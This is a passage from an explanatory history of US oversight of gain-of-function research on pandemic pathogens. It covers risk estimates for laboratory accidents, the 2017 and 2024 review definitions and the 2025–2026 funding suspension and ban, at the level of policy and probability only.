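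The assessment identified dangerous properties better than it identified the experiments that would produce them. Casagrande said it was impossible to calculate how much more a pathogen would spread between people from how much more it spread between ferrets.

In the semi-quantitative part on deliberate misuse, the firm's analysts used past incidents and security measures to choose plausible threats, then used the accident model to estimate the outbreaks that might follow. They calculated how often someone would have to secretly infect a member of the public for the risk to match that of accidents, without predicting how often attacks would occur. The answer was once every 50 to 200 years. This interval is long because laboratories monitor and isolate their workers, which makes a worker's infection much less likely to start an outbreak. Judging from how often such attacks had happened, Casagrande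 recommended giving biosecurity as much consideration as biosafety.

This break-even method does not require guessing the intentions of future attackers. But its result depends on the accident rate, and Gryphon had little evidence about that either.

*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) reports that Gryphon's draft did include an illustration of absolute risk. Gryphon's analysts knew of no laboratory infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which worked on seasonal influenza, so they assumed that three had gone unreported. Using that assumption and Gryphon's models of how infections spread, they calculated that research at all 100 laboratories would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. But the number of unreported infections was a guess, and doubling it would double the estimated risk.

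Klotz doubted that these laboratories had been free of infections, because staff who caught seasonal influenza at work would probably assume they had caught it elsewhere. He also complained that Gryphon had ignored CDC records of accidents with select agents. But he used the firm's numbers anyway to estimate the risk from a bird influenza virus that spreads through the air between mammals:

- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% per laboratory-year. Gryphon's model gave a SARS laboratory 3% of the infection risk of a seasonal influenza laboratory, so the rate falls to about 1 in 22,000.
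- About 2% of infections with seasonal influenza would start a local outbreak and about 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics. The chance of a pandemic is then 0.4% per infection, or 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year.
- If a pandemic infected a quarter of 7.3 billion people and killed 5% of them, about 90 million would die. Multiplying by 1 in 5.6 million gives 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

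Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that was expected to cause 16 deaths a year, and called for a ban on making these viruses. He also criticised Gryphon for reporting the number of years between pandemics, because a long interval can make research sound safe even when it could kill an enormous number of people. In his example, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of causing a pandemic, but the expected number of deaths would still be about 1,640.

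His calculation is fragile too, since he took one number from SARS laboratories and another from seasonal influenza and applied both to a different virus. He thought the risk might be 50 times higher because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without first causing a separate local outbreak. The estimates now looked like this:

| Estimate | Infections per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection leads to a pandemic | Pandemics per laboratory-year |
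|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, CDC data | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's numbers | 1 in 22,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
| Fouchier | Below 1 in 1 million | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |

Even without Fouchier's estimate, the highest and lowest values in the last column differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Some of this difference may be real, because the laboratories and viruses are not identical, but much of it comes from different assumptions about unreported infections and how an outbreak begins.

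### Missing data on accidents

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* why Gryphon had given only relative risks. The firm's task had included estimating the absolute risk of an accident, but the necessary data did not exist.

The largest gap concerned human error, which Gryphon found to be the main source of accident risk. People drop things and prick themselves with needles much more often than equipment fails. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to break down. People can also make an accident worse by failing to report it or to isolate themselves.

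Ritterson and Casagrande found only one usable source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of bite injuries among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For other errors they used rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Those rates may be a poor guide to errors in laboratory work, but little other data was available.

Incomplete records of laboratory accidents were another obstacle, and nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories were operating. Ritterson and Casagrande contrasted this with aviation. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then created a system that lets people report mistakes without being punished. Airline accident rates have since fallen to about a third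 of their level in the early 1970s, although other safety improvements must have contributed.

The two analysts proposed a similar system for laboratories. They also proposed spending about $5 million a year on biosafety research, roughly a thousandth of NIAID's budget. The NSABB recommended a database of incidents and near misses, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not address it. Some institutions were reluctant to share their records because they feared bad publicity or feared looking unsafe if they reported more incidents than others.

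Better records would narrow the range of estimates, but they could not directly confirm a rate as low as Fouchier's. When researchers observe no infections, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. To show that infections occur less than once in a million laboratory-years, they would need 3 million laboratory-years without an infection, which would take a hundred laboratories 30,000 years. Near misses are more useful because they are common enough to count, and analysts can combine their frequencies to estimate the chance of a rare accident. Analysts would still have to estimate how well a new virus spreads between people and how often someone would misuse it.

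### What a risk estimate leaves undecided

According to Ritterson and Casagrande, the lack of absolute numbers left people arguing about how much risk was acceptable, which distracted from the policy questions. Absolute numbers would have let regulators compare this research with other hazardous activities, but people who agree on a probability can still disagree about whether to accept it.

Klotz's comparison with research on human subjects is a good example. Sixteen expected deaths a year could mean that 16 people die every year, or that there is a 1 in 5.6 million chance each year of 90 million deaths. These are equally bad if only the average matters, but not if a global catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Calculating the expected number of deaths cannot settle which view is right.

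NIH had commissioned the bioethicist Michael Selgelid to examine these questions alongside Gryphon's work. Selgelid argued that policy should reflect the public's values and attitudes to risk as far as possible, because scientists would otherwise impose a danger on people who had no say in it. The other seven principles in his framework concerned the importance of the research question, the balance of risks and benefits, efforts to minimise risk, how manageable the remaining risk is, fairness, the quality of the evidence and international acceptance.

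Selgelid proposed treating a study's overall acceptability as a matter of degree. A project could do well on one principle and badly on another, and a less manageable risk might be acceptable if the research was important enough. HHS was stricter in 2017, when it made its eight criteria pass-or-fail.

A spectrum describes difficult cases more accurately than a pass-or-fail test, but a funding agency has to approve or refuse each project. Selgelid's principles cover what the agency should consider, but not how to weigh one consideration against another, such as a fair distribution of risk against a better chance of developing a vaccine. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same project at different points on the spectrum.

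The choice also depends on what else the money could achieve. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that an experiment's benefit should be measured by how much more it would achieve than safer research with the same funding. They thought experiments with altered influenza viruses would do badly by this measure. Gryphon's benefit assessment was more favourable to some work on coronaviruses, and Casagrande described certain alterations to these viruses as critical for developing animals in which scientists could study the human disease. In other areas, safer methods could provide some of the same benefits.

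### When severity alone can rank projects

Since experts could not agree on event likelihood, regulators might try to rank projects by severity alone. Whether this works depends on how much the severities differ. For two projects that are equally likely to produce the dangerous property:

**expected harm of A ÷ expected harm of B = (event likelihood of A ÷ event likelihood of B) × (severity of A ÷ severity of B)**

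Suppose regulators know only that each project's chance of a release is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 per year, a 1,000-fold range that is modest compared with the disagreements above. A release from project A would kill 100 million people on average, and a release from project B would kill 10,000. Even if A had the lowest possible chance of a release and B had the highest, A would cause 100 expected deaths a year and B would cause 10. Regulators can therefore tell that A is worse without knowing more about the laboratories.

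Now suppose a release from B would kill 1 million people. In the same unfavourable case, A would still cause 100 expected deaths a year but B would cause 1,000, so B would be more dangerous despite its less severe outcome. Ranking projects by severity is guaranteed to give the right order only if their severities differ by more than their event likelihoods could, which here is a factor of 1,000.

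With a smaller difference, severity may still be a useful clue. Suppose the two chances are independent, and each is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Ranking by severity would then give the wrong order in about 1 case in 18 if severity differs 100-fold, and in about 2 cases in 9 if it differs tenfold. But regulators have no good evidence that the chances follow this pattern, so these error rates are only illustrations.

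A small difference in severity may be enough when two projects share the same laboratory, staff and procedures, because their chances of a release should then be similar even if nobody knows what those chances are. Gryphon relied on the same principle when it compared altered viruses with natural ones. The requirement becomes stricter if one experiment might be more likely than the other to produce the dangerous property. If it might be 50 times more likely, the severities would have to differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

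A rule based on severity can therefore separate broad classes of research. An infection with a pathogen that does not spread between people might kill a few laboratory workers, while an escaped pandemic virus could kill tens of millions. The severities differ by a factor of more than a million, so regulators can justify extra scrutiny of research on pandemic viruses despite large uncertainty about accidents. Severity varies much less among pandemic viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths spans a factor of only 95, and differences between laboratories could easily outweigh that.

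Even a correct ranking would not be enough to decide which projects to allow. In the example, project A has a severity of 100 million deaths, but its expected harm is anywhere from 100 to 100,000 deaths a year. If its results were expected to save 5,000 lives a year, the project would be well worth funding at the low end of that range and indefensible at the high end.

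## 2016 to 2023: the enhanced potential pandemic pathogen category and its record

NSABB started drafting its recommendations before Gryphon had finished the risk assessment. It circulated a first working paper in December 2015 (NSABB, 2015), and its working group revised the text after a board meeting in January and a National Academies symposium in March. The full board unanimously approved the revised recommendations on 24 May 2016, with a few minor edits, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

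### Which research was "of concern"

The board used the name "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small subset of experiments that it thought needed extra review. In NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), this is research that experts can reasonably anticipate will generate a pathogen with both of these attributes:

1. It is "likely highly transmissible", and it could likely spread widely among people without anyone being able to control it.
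2. It is "likely highly virulent", and it would likely cause a significant amount of illness or death in people.

The 2014 funding pause had covered work expected to increase either the transmissibility or the virulence of influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. The new definition was narrower because it required the resulting pathogen to have both properties, but broader because it applied to any pathogen. Both changes were consistent with the objections David Relman had raised to the pause.

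The formal test is also narrower than the board's shorthand for it. The executive summary of the NSABB Working Group's May draft describes research that "could" generate such a pathogen. Many virus experiments could conceivably do that, but experts would expect very few to do so. A late change probably widened the category slightly. CIDRAP News reported that the board modified the definition because some countries cannot deploy public health countermeasures. A pathogen that rich countries could control with drugs and vaccines might therefore still count.

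To help the board find the limits of its definition, Gryphon's analysts had tested the draft on invented research projects, described in *Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies* (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016). At the May meeting, Corey Meyer asked the board to consider leaving out two kinds of work. One alters a dangerous natural virus without changing how dangerous it is, and the other makes a weakened laboratory strain more virulent, but no more so than the natural pathogen. The 2017 rules clearly left out the first kind, because it enhances nothing, but they did not settle the second. A restored strain is more virulent than the one the researchers started with, but no more dangerous than the pathogen already found in nature.

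The board considered banning some experiments outright. It found that the potential benefits of some studies do not justify their risks, but it did not list those studies. It preferred eight principles that reviewers could apply to any project. It also limited its definition to human pandemics, though members thought the same process might serve as a template for research that threatens farm animals or food.

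### The definition of 2017

OSTP turned the two attributes into White House guidance in January 2017. The guidance did not bind any agency, but an agency that adopted a matching review process could lift its moratorium on the paused research. HHS did both in December.

The two texts first define a *potential pandemic pathogen* as any pathogen that has both of the board's attributes. They then define an *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen* (enhanced PPP) as a potential pandemic pathogen that results from enhancing the transmissibility, the virulence, or both, of "a pathogen". The result must have both properties, but researchers need only increase one of them. H5N1 influenza is already highly virulent, so making it spread easily between people would produce an enhanced PPP, but making it more virulent without making it spread would not.

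The starting organism does not have to be a potential pandemic pathogen. If it did, the definition would exclude the ferret studies that began the dispute, because natural H5N1 does not spread easily between people.

"Reasonably anticipated" and "likely" cover different uncertainties. "Reasonably anticipated" mainly concerns whether an experiment will produce the altered virus. "Likely", which appears twice in each part of the definition, mainly concerns how that virus would behave in people. Nobody can be sure of this, because the evidence comes from animals and cell cultures. Both uncertainties belong to outcome likelihood, and neither concerns whether the virus would escape.

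If "likely" applies to each part separately, a virus can meet the definition even if it probably doesn't have both properties. Suppose experts think there is a 70% chance that an altered virus would be highly transmissible in people and a 70% chance that it would be highly virulent. If "likely" means more than 50%, the virus passes both parts. But if the two properties are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance would be lower if mutations that help a virus spread tend to make it milder.

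Neither text gives a number for "highly" or "likely", so a reviewer has to decide how bad the possible consequences must be and how probable.

### What the exclusions left out

The enhanced PPP category excludes pathogens that circulate in nature or that scientists have recovered from nature, whatever their pandemic potential. It also excludes pathogens that researchers modify during surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, or while developing and producing vaccines.

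The exclusion of natural pathogens makes sense for a virus that is already infecting people everywhere, because one more infection in a laboratory would hardly change the epidemic, but it makes less sense for a virus that has stopped circulating. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, notes that SARS infected over 8,000 people, killed about 10% of them and has caused no reported cases since 2004. An escape could bring it back. The 2017 rules did not cover work on the unmodified virus, although the older select agent list, which regulates pathogens by name, did cover it.

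The exclusions for surveillance and vaccines depend on the purpose of the work, so two laboratories could produce equally dangerous viruses and only the one not making a vaccine would need a review. HHS gave making fast-growing strains as an example of excluded vaccine work, although Gryphon had found that faster growth was the only alteration that much affected a worker's chance of infection. The exclusion probably reflects a judgement about benefits, since health agencies need vaccine strains quickly when an outbreak begins and a review would delay them.

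HHS and OSTP could also jointly remove a pathogen from the category, after consulting four other departments, if new information about its risks or benefits made the extra review inappropriate.

### One proposal, from application to decision

Suppose a laboratory asks NIAID, the NIH institute that funds most of this work, to support a study of a bird influenza virus. The natural virus has killed 30% of people with recorded infections but does not spread between people. Experts estimate a 10% chance that the study will produce a version that spreads easily between animals. If it does, they see a 60% chance that the new virus would also spread easily between people, and they expect it to remain highly virulent.

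NIH's peer reviewers first judge whether the science is good enough to fund. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that they also review the safety plan, as they do for any project with a biological hazard. Reviewers therefore consider event likelihood to some extent early in the ordinary grant process, but this does not determine whether the project needs the special review.

A NIAID programme officer then checks whether the project might fall in the category, and an institute committee decides. None of the exclusions applies. The committee judges severity from the natural virus's record and from how widely a transmissible version could spread. The 60% figure is enough to meet the "likely" standard. The committee also has to decide whether a 1 in 10 chance of success means that the study is "reasonably anticipated" to create the virus. The project goes to the department if any realistic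 chance is enough, but not if the phrase means more likely than not. Under NIAID's internal guidance, staff were to err on the side of inclusion, so they would probably refer it.

At this point, the laboratory can also change or remove the experiments that would need department-level review, or submit a new proposal.

If the project goes ahead unchanged, a group of experts at HHS compares it with the eight criteria that HHS set in 2017.

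| Criterion | A question about the invented proposal | Factor judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound | Can the study show whether the virus could adapt to mammals? | None |
| 2. The expected pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic | Could a virus like this plausibly start one? | Severity |
| 3. The risks are justified when compared with the benefits to society | Is better warning of a natural pandemic worth the danger? | All three |
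| 4. No feasible, equally effective method poses less risk | Would a study of natural strains answer the same question? | All three, compared between methods |
| 5. The investigator and institution can work safely and securely and respond to accidents | Has the laboratory followed its safety procedures in the past? | Event likelihood |
| 6. The researchers will communicate the results responsibly | Could someone misuse the published details? | Event likelihood |
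| 7. The type of funding allows oversight throughout the project | Can NIAID add conditions if the results are alarming? | Event likelihood |
| 8. The research is ethically justifiable | Who would bear the risk, and who would benefit? | None directly |

HHS also told reviewers to take extra care with projects expected to have any of seven effects, which closely match those in the 2012 policy on dual use research. But these effects mattered only after a project had entered the category, so an experiment that would help a virus evade immunity did not trigger a review for that reason alone.

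The criteria differ in places from NSABB's 2016 principles. The board wanted funded research to have a high impact on its field, whereas HHS asked only that it be scientifically sound. The board also required scientific evidence that the expected pathogen could arise by natural processes. This would have ruled out making a virus that nature could not produce, since such a virus would reveal little about natural threats. The 2017 texts instead require the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic. That wording is less clear about wholly artificial viruses, since making one could itself create a credible source of a pandemic.

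If HHS's reviewers are satisfied with the laboratory but think that one experiment adds danger without adding much knowledge, they can recommend funding on condition that the researchers change that experiment. NIAID does not have to follow this advice. According to GAO, the National Security Council had decided that only the funding agency could award money and attach conditions to it. If NIAID funds the project, it writes the precautions into the terms of the award and reports the decision to HHS and the White House.

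The overall chance of producing the dangerous virus is about 6% (0.1 × 0.6). But the expected harm is still very uncertain when NIAID decides, because nobody has been required to estimate the chance that the virus will escape.

### Four referrals in nearly eight years

NIH referred four projects to HHS between the end of 2017 and July 2025. All involved NIAID, and HHS funded enhanced PPP work in only two.

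Those two projects had passed peer review in 2013, before the category existed. Both concerned highly pathogenic bird influenza. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a list kept by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the reviews, shows that one was about how H7N9 viruses spread through the air. The 2014 pause stopped the experiments it covered, and the researchers used the money for other work. NIAID referred both projects for review in 2018. According to HHS, the review group found them acceptable after recommending changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and concluded that no equally effective, safer method could answer the same questions. NIAID released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

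The third project, referred in 2019, also involved influenza. The review group accepted part of the enhanced PPP work, subject to extra precautions, but NIAID was more cautious and instead funded alternative approaches that involved no enhanced PPPs. NIAID referred a fourth project in 2024 and funded none of it.

Only four projects reached department-level review. By comparison, GAO reports that NIH found 21 projects or awards with experiments that fell under the 2014 pause, and that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the 2012 list. This difference does not show that NIH missed cases, because most of the work on listed agents would not have created anything with pandemic potential.

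The count of four projects is hard to interpret because it leaves out what happened earlier in the process. Researchers may have avoided such experiments, or removed them when NIAID's committee raised the issue, in which case the rules affected more than four projects. But the count would also be low if agencies failed to recognise research that belonged in the category. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without a record of the proposals that agencies considered but did not refer.

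The CDC told GAO that it had received no requests to fund enhanced PPP research as of September 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration said it had not funded any. The HHS framework did not cover privately funded work. NSABB had recommended in 2016 that the government find ways to oversee this kind of research regardless of who funded it, but officials could not tell GAO how much of it was privately funded.

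### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-known dispute about the category concerns a grant that NIH did not refer for review. EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, used the grant to study the risk that SARS-like coronaviruses would spread from bats to people, and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. After COVID-19 appeared, members of Congress asked NIH whether it had paid for dangerous experiments there.

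According to GAO, NIH gave two reasons for handling the grant through its ordinary process. Officials said the bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they infected people. They also did not expect the proposed experiments to make the viruses more virulent or more transmissible in humans.

The 2017 definition is based on what an experiment would produce, and the starting organism can be any pathogen, so the argument about the original viruses is not enough on its own. A virus that has never infected anyone could be modified into one that infects people. Its history is relevant only as evidence about the likely result, so NIH's case depends on its prediction about the experiments.

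That prediction was difficult to make. EcoHealth Alliance's report on its second year of work described SARS-like chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses. NIH staff flagged this as a risk and, in the next award, required the researchers to stop work on any chimera that grew better than its parent strain by more than a specified amount. Officials told GAO they had chosen growth as a warning sign because there was too little data on the new viruses' virulence and transmissibility.

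Critics argued that the chimeras should have gone to department-level review. Their case is stronger if uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is itself a reason for scrutiny. But under a test of what experts "reasonably anticipate", a project stays out of the category unless experts have a positive reason to expect the dangerous result. The less they know about a group of viruses, the easier it is for them to say honestly that they don't expect that result.

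NIH's growth limit partly made up for this. It was a second trigger based on what the researchers observed, so nobody had to predict the result. It was imperfect, since a virus can grow well in a laboratory and still spread poorly between people. It also relied on the researchers to measure and report growth promptly. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth Alliance had not adequately monitored the organisations it passed money to, and moved to end that part of the grant.

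None of this shows where the COVID-19 virus came from. The research a grant funds can be dangerous even if it falls outside the definition and did not cause a pandemic.

### The Boston University virus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a study of a chimera made from two strains of the COVID-19 virus. In mice, the chimera was deadlier than the omicron strain but less deadly than the original strain.

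The result shows why "enhancement" is hard to judge. The new virus was more virulent than omicron but less virulent than the original strain, and the 2017 definition does not say which parent is the right comparison. One could ignore both parents and ask only how dangerous the new virus is, which fits a consequence-defined category better. But the answer would depend on how much immunity people had by late 2022, which experiments in mice cannot show.

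The select agent rules, which apply to a list of agents, did not cover the virus either. In April 2021 an official at another institution had voluntarily told the CDC about planned research that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. The CDC responded that November by adding chimeras of the COVID-19 virus and the 2003 SARS virus to the list. The Boston University chimera combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus and had no material from the 2003 virus, so it was not listed. The case shows how lists can fail, since within a year of the CDC's update a similar experiment fell outside the list.

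### The undefined threshold

GAO audited the HHS framework between September 2021 and January 2023. Its main criticism was that the framework gave no standard for "reasonably anticipated". HHS could review only the projects that agencies sent it, so agencies that understood the phrase differently would send different projects, and HHS would not know about the ones they left out.

One expert told the auditors that some people could take the phrase to mean that an enhanced PPP was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Either reading would exclude the hypothetical influenza project above, which has a 1 in 10 chance of success, even though the category was meant to cover the kind of pathogen it could produce.

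HHS had referred agencies to NSABB's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that the examples repeated the definition without explaining how likely the result had to be. Officials at HHS and the CDC agreed that more clarity would help, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate. GAO was not persuaded, because NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance.

NSABB had foreseen a version of this problem at its May 2016 meeting, where board members worried that one institution's review committee might flag a study while another's passed the same kind of work. Patrick Fitch proposed that the government collect data on the committees' decisions. Shared records of past decisions could have given "reasonably anticipated" a clearer meaning over time, much as court rulings clarify a vague law.

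But the department's review group published very little. HHS did not reveal who its members were or how they applied the criteria, and GAO could not judge whether they had the right expertise. Officials said staff had received threats because people associated them with gain-of-function research, and that applicants needed to keep unfunded ideas confidential. These are serious reasons to withhold names and details of proposals, but weaker reasons not to explain how the group weighs a laboratory's safety record or what it counts as an adequate benefit.

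GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and publish more about its reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The government-wide policy of 2024 did include a definition, but GAO reported that HHS had not implemented either recommendation as of December 2025.

### How wide the category should be

Even a clearer threshold would leave open how severe the outcome has to be. Critics of the 2017 definition thought it was too narrow because it required both high transmissibility and high virulence. A virus that infects 3 billion people and kills 0.5% of them causes 15 million deaths, as does one that infects 300 million and kills 5%. A reviewer might call only the second virus "highly virulent" and leave the first out of the category.

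Immune evasion is another gap. If a virus already spreads easily but most people are immune to it, a change that lets it evade their immunity could cause a new pandemic without making the virus more virulent. Casagrande told NSABB in May 2016 that its draft did not fit well with Gryphon's findings on this kind of research. The 2017 texts do not state whether evading immunity counts as greater transmissibility. An agency could reasonably decide that it does, because the virus then spreads further in a real population, or that it does not.

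Researchers who favoured a narrow category mostly worried about its effect on ordinary virology. The NSABB Working Group had found that most gain-of-function studies raise no significant concerns, so a wide definition would send much harmless work to reviewers who would then approve it. Ritterson told the board that the 2014 pause had led many researchers to stop work because they feared it might apply to them.

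Support for the board's approach extended beyond virology. The American Association of Immunologists largely favoured the draft recommendations but still had some concerns (Gross, 2016). When HHS ended the pause, NIH director Francis Collins defended the research as important for understanding and countering rapidly evolving pathogens, in remarks carried by Feedstuffs. In its 2026 review, GAO found that such research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

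The COVID-19 pandemic showed that broad oversight can seriously hinder the response to an outbreak. The CDC never put the ordinary COVID-19 virus on the select agent list. If it had, laboratories would have had to report every patient sample in which they identified the virus, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have done the work needed to develop treatments. The law allowed the CDC to exempt a laboratory for at most 60 days, far less than the pandemic lasted. But leaving the virus off the list meant that the select agent programme did not oversee risky experiments on it.

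This is a good argument against applying the full select agent rules to a virus that hospitals test for every day. It is a weaker argument against a wider trigger for reviewing research proposals, because reviewing a few planned experiments doesn't interfere with hospital testing. Officials can reasonably include many harmless projects in a wider category if most projects need only a short check, but not if every project waits a year for a decision.

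In February 2022, NIH asked NSABB to evaluate the 2017 rules and the policies on dual use research. The evaluation considered whether the rules achieved their purpose and how they affected researchers and institutions. NSABB (2023) discussed the results on 27 January 2023, nine days after GAO published its audit. The board found its own definition too narrow because it emphasized pathogens that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent, which could cause agencies to overlook other research that might lead to a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the board recommended in its draft report that the scope of review be widened and some exclusions removed.

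A lower threshold for severity would cover the virus that infects 3 billion people and kills 0.5% of them. It would not necessarily have covered the EcoHealth Alliance grant, because NIH did not expect the experiments to make the viruses any more dangerous. The lack of a standard for how likely a bad result must be would also matter more under a wider category, because agencies would have to make that judgment for many more projects.

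## 2024 to 2026: wider categories, a suspension and a funding ban

In May 2024 OSTP issued a government-wide policy that addressed the two main complaints about the 2017 rules. NSABB had found the category too narrow, and GAO had found that HHS gave no standard for "reasonably anticipated". The new policy merged the rules on dual use research with those on enhanced pathogens. Agencies and institutions had a year to prepare before it took effect on 6 May 2025.

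### Category 1: a longer list of agents

The U.S. Government divided the research into two categories. Category 1 replaced the older policies on dual use research and kept their basic design. A project belonged to it if it met three conditions:

1. It involved a listed agent or toxin.
2. Experts could reasonably anticipate at least one of nine outcomes.
3. The institution or the funding agency judged that the work was dual use research of concern.

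The list grew well beyond the 15 agents of 2012. It covered all select agents, all pathogens in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the group below. It also covered human pathogens that NIH had not assigned to a group if federal safety guidance recommended biosafety level 3 or 4. Institutions had to assess how much containment a newly discovered or chimeric agent needed, and the policy covered any agent they assessed at level 3 or 4. Unlike the 2012 list, the policy could therefore cover a previously unknown virus.

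Officials also made some exceptions. They left out several pathogens that would otherwise have qualified, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

The nine outcomes were greater transmissibility, virulence, toxicity or stability; a changed host range; resistance to treatment; escape from diagnostic tests; escape from existing immunity; and greater host susceptibility. Most were effects already listed in the 2012 policy, divided more finely. The third condition excluded projects that met the first two but posed no significant threat. Without it, the category would have included much ordinary work on the listed agents.

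### Category 2: a lower bar for pandemic pathogens

Category 2 replaced the 2017 rules and had no list of pathogens. It covered work that experts could reasonably anticipate would create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). The definition resembles the 2017 one, but nearly every part changed.

| Part of the definition | 2017: enhanced PPP | 2024: PEPP |
|---|---|---|
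| Spread | "Likely highly transmissible" and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably | Likely capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably |
| Disease | "Likely highly virulent" and likely to cause significant illness or death | Likely to cause "moderate to severe disease" or death |
| Type of enhancement | Transmissibility, virulence or both | Transmissibility, virulence or escape from existing immunity |
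| Further condition | None | May pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security |
| "Reasonably anticipated" | No definition | Experts would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood" |
| Extinct pathogens | No separate rule | Category 2 covers work that creates or uses them, even unmodified |

Dropping the word "highly" meant that a pathogen no longer had to be exceptionally deadly, though it still had to be capable of spreading uncontrollably, which few are. It is not clear how deadly it still had to be. The government's guidance excluded the omicron lineage of the COVID-19 virus, which had a recorded death rate below 0.5%, so a virus that infected billions of people and killed 1 in 200 of them would have been a borderline case.

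The new wording also made clear that escape from existing immunity counted as an enhancement in itself, which the 2017 definition had left open.

The rule on extinct pathogens only partly closed another gap. The policy gave the smallpox viruses and the 1918 influenza virus as examples but did not name the 2003 SARS virus, whose natural form the 2017 category had also left out.

The invented bird influenza study described earlier had a 10% chance of producing a version of the virus that spreads easily between animals, and a 60% chance that this version would also spread easily between people. Under the 2024 definition, most experts would probably call a 10% chance non-trivial, and many who multiplied the two figures would probably say the same of the resulting 6%. The study would then go to review.

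The review changed less than the categories did. The researcher was now the first person responsible for flagging the project, and a committee at the institution confirmed the category and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. A group of experts in the department then advised the funding agency, which had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks. Approval still depended partly on how well the laboratory was run.

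### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy's effective date, so universities never found out how well the policy would work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already prepared to follow the policy when the order directed OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days.

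The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) justifies this almost entirely by the severity of the possible harm. Its opening section lists possible effects of unrestricted research, including widespread deaths, an impaired health system and weaker national security. It also accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous work with too little oversight.

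The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes and could have significant societal consequences. The definition included no list of agents and did not require that the result be able to cause a pandemic.

Two days later, in its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for research that met the order's definition. A second *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, covered existing projects. NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries of concern and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for all other work that met the definition. Researchers had until 30 June to check their own projects for any such work NIH had missed.

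Unlike the pause of 2014, the suspension was compulsory for existing grants, and NIH refused to consider exceptions.

### How many projects NIH suspended

The best available count comes from Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. From press reports and its own review, it counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group had an interest in the outcome, but its total is consistent with the "dozens of grants" that scientific societies complained about that July.

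That is about twice the 21 projects or awards that NIH had found to fall under the 2014 pause, and ten times the four that it referred for review under the 2017 rules. The comparison with the four referrals overstates the change somewhat, because the order's definition also included the kind of work that the dual use policies had covered. But this does not explain the inclusion of tuberculosis, because officials had specifically left the tuberculosis bacterium off the Category 1 list a year earlier.

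The wording of the order probably explains much of this. Tuberculosis researchers often need to know how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs or survives an immune response, and both subjects come close to outcomes in the definition. Only the clause about significant societal consequences could exclude such work, and a reviewer who considers tuberculosis a serious airborne disease could easily decide that the work meets it.

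In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, including Treatment Action Group. They called the suspensions "far broader than intended" and reported that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had carried out safely for more than 40 years. They also described disagreement within the government about how to apply the order.

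The safety record is evidence about how likely a harmful event is, which the order's definition leaves out. When research is suspended as soon as it meets the definition, there is no later stage at which a good record could help.

The suspension also lasted longer than the planned 120 days, which ended on 2 September 2025. OSTP did not approve a replacement policy until 20 July 2026, more than ten months later.

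### The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy

The US government released the new policy on 28 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Under the policy, research is DGOF if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, and if it could also result in "significant negative societal consequences".

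Without the second condition, the seven outcomes would cover a lot of routine biology. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from the policy.

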